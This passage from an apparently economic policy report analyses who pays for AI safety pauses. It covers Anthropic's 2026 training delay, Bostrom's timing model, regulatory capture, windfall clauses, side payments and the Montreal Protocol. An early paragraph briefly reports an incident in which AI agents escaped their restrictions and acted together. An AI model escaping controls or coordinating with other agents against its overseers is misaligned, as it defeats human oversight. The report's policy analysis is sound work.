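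Tan's model can explain some of the slowdown. An accident damages the company where it happens as well as showing that AI is dangerous, and in the model this private damage delays deployment. OpenAI, unlike its rivals, faced a Senate investigation and the possible loss of customers' trust.

The accident also gave information about how safe the systems were, whereas Tan considers only what a warning would show about the size of a catastrophe. If both sides lower their estimate of *π* from 0.9 to 0.8, racing is delayed only slightly, starting at a value of 12.5 instead of 11.1. The effect is larger if one company learns that it is less safe than its rival. That company should then wait much longer, though its rival should be more eager to lead. Anthropic's partial pause doesn't fit that prediction well, although its own accidents may have made it less confident that it was the safer company.

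Nobody knows how fast the companies would have moved without the attack, and a few months is a short time to judge its effects. The attack was also fairly similar to the danger that worries researchers most, since AI agents had escaped their restrictions and acted together. If an accident that relevant led only to voluntary promises and pauses of a few weeks, a less relevant one would probably achieve less. A much more destructive accident might lead to binding rules, but a policy that relies on one assumes it would be survivable.

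## Who pays for caution

The companies that paused in 2026 bore most of the cost themselves, although everyone shared whatever safety resulted. A delay that everyone thinks is worthwhile may still not happen if those who would pay for it are not those who would benefit.

### Where the costs fall

A developer that slows down loses revenue and may also fall behind its rivals. Falling behind mostly transfers the advantage to those rivals, and a joint slowdown avoids much of that loss. A joint slowdown can even suit a company that is already earning well. The blog post *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026) calls it convenient for Anthropic if competitors stop while it keeps taking in billions.

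Investors lose money when caution leaves computers underused. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) puts Anthropic's committed infrastructure spending at $900.9 billion. If a developer's data centres, worth $100 billion, stood idle for six weeks, investors expecting a 10% annual return would lose about $1.2 billion. The loss is smaller if the computers can serve customers instead, but a developer with few customers doesn't have that option.

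Safety rules also impose fixed costs, which take a larger share of revenue at small companies. If tests and audits cost $20 million a year, that is 0.04% of revenue for a company that earns $50 billion, but 40% for one that earns $50 million. Open-weight developers, which publish their models' weights for anyone to download, also cannot monitor how people use a published model or take it back, so they could not comply with a rule that required either.

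Delay also harms people who need what AI might provide. A slower search for medicines hurts the sick, and slower growth hurts the poor most. A developer's accounts don't include either group's losses.

The gains from caution are spread much more widely than the costs. According to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, Anthropic warned investors that a serious accident with any company's frontier AI could bring public backlash and sweeping regulation that hurt its own business. Each developer therefore has a financial interest in its rivals' caution. Later generations may gain the most, but they can't pay anyone today. A government can borrow on their behalf and leave them part of the debt, although they have no say in the terms.

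### A pause that nobody wants to pay for

Suppose one of five developers would lose 10 by pausing, while all five, including that one, would gain 3 each. The total gain is 15, so the pause is worth making for the group. But the developer would gain only 3 from its own pause and end up 7 worse off, so it doesn't pause.

The other four would gain 3 each, or 12 in total, and a payment of 7 would cover the first developer's loss. If they split the payment equally, each pays 1.75 and comes out 1.25 ahead. Yet each would rather let the others pay. If one refuses, the remaining three can still pay 2.33 each and come out 0.67 ahead, while the one that refused keeps its full 3. If two refuse, the deal fails because the remaining two would have to pay 3.50 each for something worth 3 to each of them.

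A contract that takes effect only if all four sign would remove this temptation, because there would be no pause if any developer refused. It would also let each developer hold out for a smaller share of the bill.

The deal is easier to reach if part of the cost of pausing is business lost to the other four developers. If that part is 6 of the 10, the four gain 18 in total and can easily afford to pay 7. The pause then costs the five developers as a group only 4.

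A pause is much harder to arrange if most of the benefit goes to outsiders. If it were worth 1.5 to each of the five developers, their combined gain of 7.5 would not cover the cost of 10. They would not pause even if it were worth 1,000 to the rest of the world. Billions of people can't negotiate with five companies, so governments would have to pay for the pause or require it.

### What Anthropic's delay cost

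Anthropic's decision to postpone pretraining by at least six weeks shows how hard it is to measure what a developer loses by being cautious. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. If those people stay in their new jobs, their absence could slow the company for longer than the postponement itself.

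*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by thezvi, puts Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, or about $1.3 billion a week. If the next model would raise revenue by a fifth, selling it six weeks later would cost the company roughly $1.6 billion in lost sales, plus whatever it lost by falling behind.

An earlier delay may have set Anthropic back further. The technology blog techtrenches.dev quotes Amodei as saying that the company probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding back its Mythos model from February to June. The loss from a delay also grows as progress speeds up. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, a six-week delay gives up about as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have a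 year before.

Anthropic had already told investors about the postponed training run in its October prospectus, the document a company publishes before selling shares to the public. It said it had delayed pretraining by more than a month to protect its model weights from theft. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that Anthropic also warned that such pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind its competitors. The company told investors that its directors must weigh its public purpose against shareholders' interests, which might lower the value of the shares. On thezvi's reading, it also claimed that it would lose to its rivals if it did not use AI to improve AI. A company that believes this can accept a six-week delay, but probably not a long pause on its own.

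Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% at the opening on 30 November, the day Amodei published his essay, and ended the day up 15.9% at $106.45, which suggests that investors may not have thought the delay expensive. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* puts the company's value at around $1.3 trillion, so the day's gain was worth roughly $200 billion.

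At most, the rise suggests that investors did not consider a six-week delay a serious loss. It does not show that caution is profitable, because the delay was already known and investors may have been reacting to something else. The index company MSCI was adding the shares to its global indexes that day, as techtrenches.dev points out, so funds that copy those indexes had to buy them. Nolan also mentions weekend rumours that Anthropic had found a way to break encryption with AI.

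As the same blogger argues, nobody outside Anthropic can check the dates, and Anthropic alone decides when its safeguards are good enough. Meanwhile, the company released new versions of two models on 9 November. The blogger accepts that Anthropic probably delayed something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. But if outsiders can't verify a delay, they can't safely pay for one, since a company could claim compensation for a pause it had planned anyway.

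### The cost of delay in lives

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) argues that the greatest harm from delay is the loss of life. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks a superintelligence with the right goals could cure diseases and reverse ageing. He therefore compares building one to risky surgery on a patient who would otherwise die, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette.

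His simplest calculation assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average. If AI kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, the annual chance of death would be about 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of 1/0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years. Let *x* be the chance that building the AI kills everyone. Building it now gives people more years on average than never building it if

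(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true whenever *x* is below 97%.

The limit depends heavily on the assumptions. It would be 33% if AI added only 20 years to people's lives, and 44% if life expectancy rose to 1,400 years but people valued each future year 3% less than the one before.

Bostrom also considers waiting while safety research lowers the risk. In his model, waiting another year is worthwhile if it improves the odds of a safe launch enough to outweigh the deaths during that year. The table applies this reasoning to the same life expectancies, without discounting. The columns give the share of the remaining risk that research removes each year.

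| Risk if launched today | 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No wait | No wait | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | No wait | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | No wait | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |

Waiting achieves too little to be worthwhile if research makes almost no progress, and a short wait is enough if progress is very fast. Under many assumptions, Bostrom recommends moving quickly until developers can build the system, then pausing briefly before full deployment. He also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

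This basic model overstates how many people would die during a short delay because it assumes a constant death rate. With an average of 40 years left to live, 2.5% of people, or 200 million, would die each year. The actual figure is 170,000 a day, which is 62 million a year or about 0.8%, because so many people are young. At that rate, the best wait increases from the eight months in the table to 11 years. The death rate of people now alive would rise as they aged, so the best wait is between the two.

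An average also hides a conflict between the old, who are harmed most by delay, and the young, who are harmed most by haste. Suppose research removes a tenth of the risk each year. Someone with a 6% annual chance of dying, roughly that of an 80-year-old, would do best if developers launched once the risk had fallen to 36%. Someone with a 0.1% chance, more typical of a 20-year-old, would do best if they waited until the risk was about 0.3%.

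Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* counts only the interests of people alive today. In a note to the online version, he acknowledges leaving out possible future people and says that anyone choosing a timeline should also consider other important factors. A commenter objects that readers will still quote the paper in favour of acceleration, although it assumes away almost every moral and practical problem. The reply is that counting only living people may be one part of a more complex ethics, so its implications are worth knowing.

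In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that Bostrom's calculation leaves out what people want, including their concern for future generations. He thinks most people would refuse even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000. He also criticises Bostrom for not discussing consent, which he would want from a solid majority of the world's population.

Bostrom is right that people can die because of a delay, and a case for restraint is incomplete if it ignores those deaths. But his figures apply to delaying a superintelligence that would otherwise have worked, so they don't measure the harm of every slowdown. About 7 million people die in an ordinary six weeks, but Anthropic's delay did not cause those deaths. Researchers could still use existing models to look for medicines, and nobody knows whether the delay will postpone any cure.

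### Are safety rules a way to shut out competitors?

Regulatory capture happens when established companies shape regulation to protect themselves from competition. In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, accused Anthropic of pursuing it by stirring up fear. The technology consultant Eric Miller makes the case at more length in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026). He imagines brand-name drug makers designing an approval process too expensive for generic drug makers. He argues that only rich companies could afford independent safety tests, and that a ten-person start-up could not comply with rules written for a company of Anthropic's size. He adds that limits on open models would push customers towards paid services like Anthropic's.

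One answer is that the rules would exempt small companies. California's SB 53 imposes its heaviest duties only on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and Amodei's proposals apply only to companies at or near the frontier. These limits protect a ten-person start-up, but not a company trying to catch up with the leaders. As techtrenches.dev points out, such a company would face the same tests and waiting periods with a fraction of the money. Exempting it would be hard to justify, because a developer's lack of money doesn't make its model safer.

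A levy on revenue would solve much of this problem. If a public agency ran the tests and charged each developer 0.04% of its revenue, the $50 billion company would still pay $20 million, but the $50 million company would pay only $20,000. The levy wouldn't help open-weight developers whose models were too dangerous to publish, because any effective rule would require them to give up their practice of publishing model weights.

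Anthropic's conduct gives mixed evidence about its motives. A company that wanted protection would presumably ask for rules that shielded it from lawsuits and overrode stricter state laws. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by thezvi, quotes Amodei as saying that obeying a new law should not protect companies from liability and that states should mostly be free to go further. But according to techtrenches.dev, Anthropic had promoted a draft bill in Congress weeks earlier that would have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluators and incident reports. An Anthropic policy official later said the company would revise that part.

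Even a self-interested company can be right about a danger, so the details of a rule matter more than who proposed it. A rule that made developers wait before using a new model to build its successor would slow the leading companies, including Anthropic. A rule requiring an expensive licence that existing companies already held would deserve much more suspicion.

### Sharing the prize

Developers have more reason to cut corners on safety when the winner keeps everything. In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a windfall clause, under which AI companies would promise to donate a large share of any extremely large profits to good causes.

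Bova and colleagues add this promise to the race in which safety costs speed. The leader's safety level in that race is its lead divided by enmity, where enmity measures how bad it is to lose to a successful rival. The clause replaces the enmity *e* with

*e* × (1 − *τ*) / (1 − *τw*),

where *τ* is the share of the prize that the winner gives away, and *w* measures how little the companies care about the causes that receive it. If *w* is 0, they value the donation as much as winning the money themselves. If *w* is 1, they think it no better than a disaster.

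The table returns to the earlier example, in which the lead was 0.2 and enmity was 0.5, and sets *w* at 0.2.

| Share given away | Chance of disaster | Leader's expected payoff | Runner-up's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Half | 28% | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| Two thirds | 0% | 0.87 | 0.70 |

The leader does better by promising two thirds of the prize because it no longer has to gamble to win. This result depends on what causes the enmity. If *w* were 1, the clause would leave enmity unchanged and make nobody safer.

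Bova and colleagues find that companies gain most from signing the clause when the race is most dangerous, and that they rarely want to withdraw after learning who is ahead. In their design, the clause takes effect only if every competitor signs. Signing early costs little because most companies don't expect profits large enough to trigger a payment. The main weakness is enforcement, since a company with profits that large might be powerful enough to obstruct the courts. The clause also provides no money for a pause today.

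Tan suggests prize-sharing as a way to close the "suicide region", where rivals race to deploy an AI although deployment isn't worthwhile in itself. The follower would receive a share *S* of the AI's value. Let *K* be each side's expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − *π*)*D*. Setting the value at which racing starts equal to the value at which deployment becomes worthwhile gives

*I* / ((1 − 2*S*)*π*) = (*I* + *K*) / ((1 − *S*)*π*),

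and therefore

*S* = *K* / (*I* + 2*K*).

If the cost of deployment *I* is 10 and *K* is 100, *S* is 100/210, or 47.6%. The next table shows the effect of smaller shares when *π* is 0.9.

| Follower's share | Value at which racing starts | Value at which deployment is worthwhile for the leader |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 11 | 122 |
| 20% | 19 | 153 |
| 40% | 56 | 204 |
| 47.6% | 233 | 233 |

The winner has to give up 47.6% of the prize for both thresholds to equal 233, the value at which deployment becomes worthwhile for the two sides together. Even giving up 40% delays racing only until the value reaches 56, and it leaves a wider gap between the two thresholds than no sharing does.

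Tan considers prize-sharing and liability complementary, and the numbers support this. Without sharing, delaying racing until 233 required a penalty of 2,000 for a failed deployment. If the follower gets a quarter of the prize, a penalty of 950 is enough. Moderate sharing combined with a moderate penalty may be easier to enforce than an extreme penalty alone.

### Paying others to hold back

Side payments, which compensate a party for restraint that benefits others, deal more directly with the cost of a pause. In the five-developer example, the others would pay the 7. For American companies, antitrust law would be an obstacle here too. In *FTC v. Actavis* (2013), the Supreme Court ruled that a drug company can violate antitrust law by paying a rival to delay a cheaper version of its drug, so the money would probably have to come from governments.

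Payments can also encourage the activity they are meant to stop. Under a UN carbon-credit scheme, some chemical plants appear to have produced extra waste gas because destroying it earned them so much. A standing offer to pay developers for pausing could attract companies that would never have reached the frontier. A government could limit this by paying only for costs that inspectors had verified, such as extra security or unused computing time.

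States could also receive technology instead of money for pacing. In the prisoner's dilemma at the start of the report, a state gets 5 by racing against a rival that paces and 4 by pacing too. If states that pace also get access to AI medicines and other technology worth 1.5, each state gets 5.5 from mutual pacing, which becomes an equilibrium. Mutual racing remains an equilibrium too, because a state that paces while its rival races gets only 1.5, compared with 2 if it races. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty offers a similar exchange, in which states that give up nuclear weapons keep the right to peaceful nuclear technology. However, withholding medicines from a state that races would punish sick people for a decision they did not make.

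Public funding for safety research would reduce the burden of caution as well as share it. In the waiting-time table, the delay for a 50% risk is more than nine years if research removes a tenth of the risk each year, but less than four if it removes half. Faster safety research would therefore help the people who lose most by waiting. Governments could also publish the results so that small developers don't have to repeat the work.

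The best-known precedent for sharing the cost of restraint between countries is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Poorer countries had released few of these chemicals, and China and India did not join at first. In 1990 the members agreed to create a Multilateral Fund, paid for by industrialised countries. It covers the extra cost of complying (the "incremental costs" in the treaty), such as converting a refrigerator factory to a safer coolant. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The treaty also gave countries other reasons to join, since it restricted trade with non-members and allowed poorer countries more time to comply.

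Paying countries to restrain AI development would be harder. Factories could replace ozone-depleting chemicals with substitutes that did nearly the same job, so officials could calculate the extra cost. Nobody can calculate what a country would lose by not building a superintelligence, and no substitute offers the same power. The countries that would have to give up the most are also among the richest and strongest. A fund on the Montreal model would be more useful for helping other countries set up testing agencies, join inspections and benefit from safe AI.

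### Why there is no neutral way to split the bill

People usually defend one of three principles for splitting a cost: it should fall on those who caused the problem, those who can best afford to pay, or those who benefit from the solution. These principles often agree when a rich factory pollutes its own river, but they conflict badly over AI. The shares in the table are invented, and each column divides a bill of 100.

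| Countries | By danger created | By income | By number of people protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| With frontier developers | 90 | 45 | 20 |
| Other rich countries | 10 | 35 | 15 |
| Poorer countries | 0 | 20 | 65 |

Poorer countries pay nothing under the first principle and 65 under the third. Measuring the benefit in money would move most of the bill back to rich countries, because rich people can pay more to avoid the same danger. That wouldn't settle the matter, because it treats a poor person's safety as worth less than a rich person's.

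The principles also lead to different conclusions about side payments. If whoever creates a danger should pay, the first of the five developers should bear the whole cost of 10, and asking its potential victims for 7 looks like extortion. If the beneficiaries should pay, the request is reasonable. Either arrangement could produce the pause, but making the developer pay requires an authority that can compel it to stop. No such authority exists between states, so countries that want restraint may have to pay for it even if they think they owe nothing.

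A mixed arrangement could avoid some of the conflict. Developers could pay for testing and securing their own models, because they create those risks and profit from them. Richer countries could fund research and inspections according to their income. But patients who die waiting for a treatment would still suffer a harm that none of the three principles singles them out to bear, and no later payment could compensate them.
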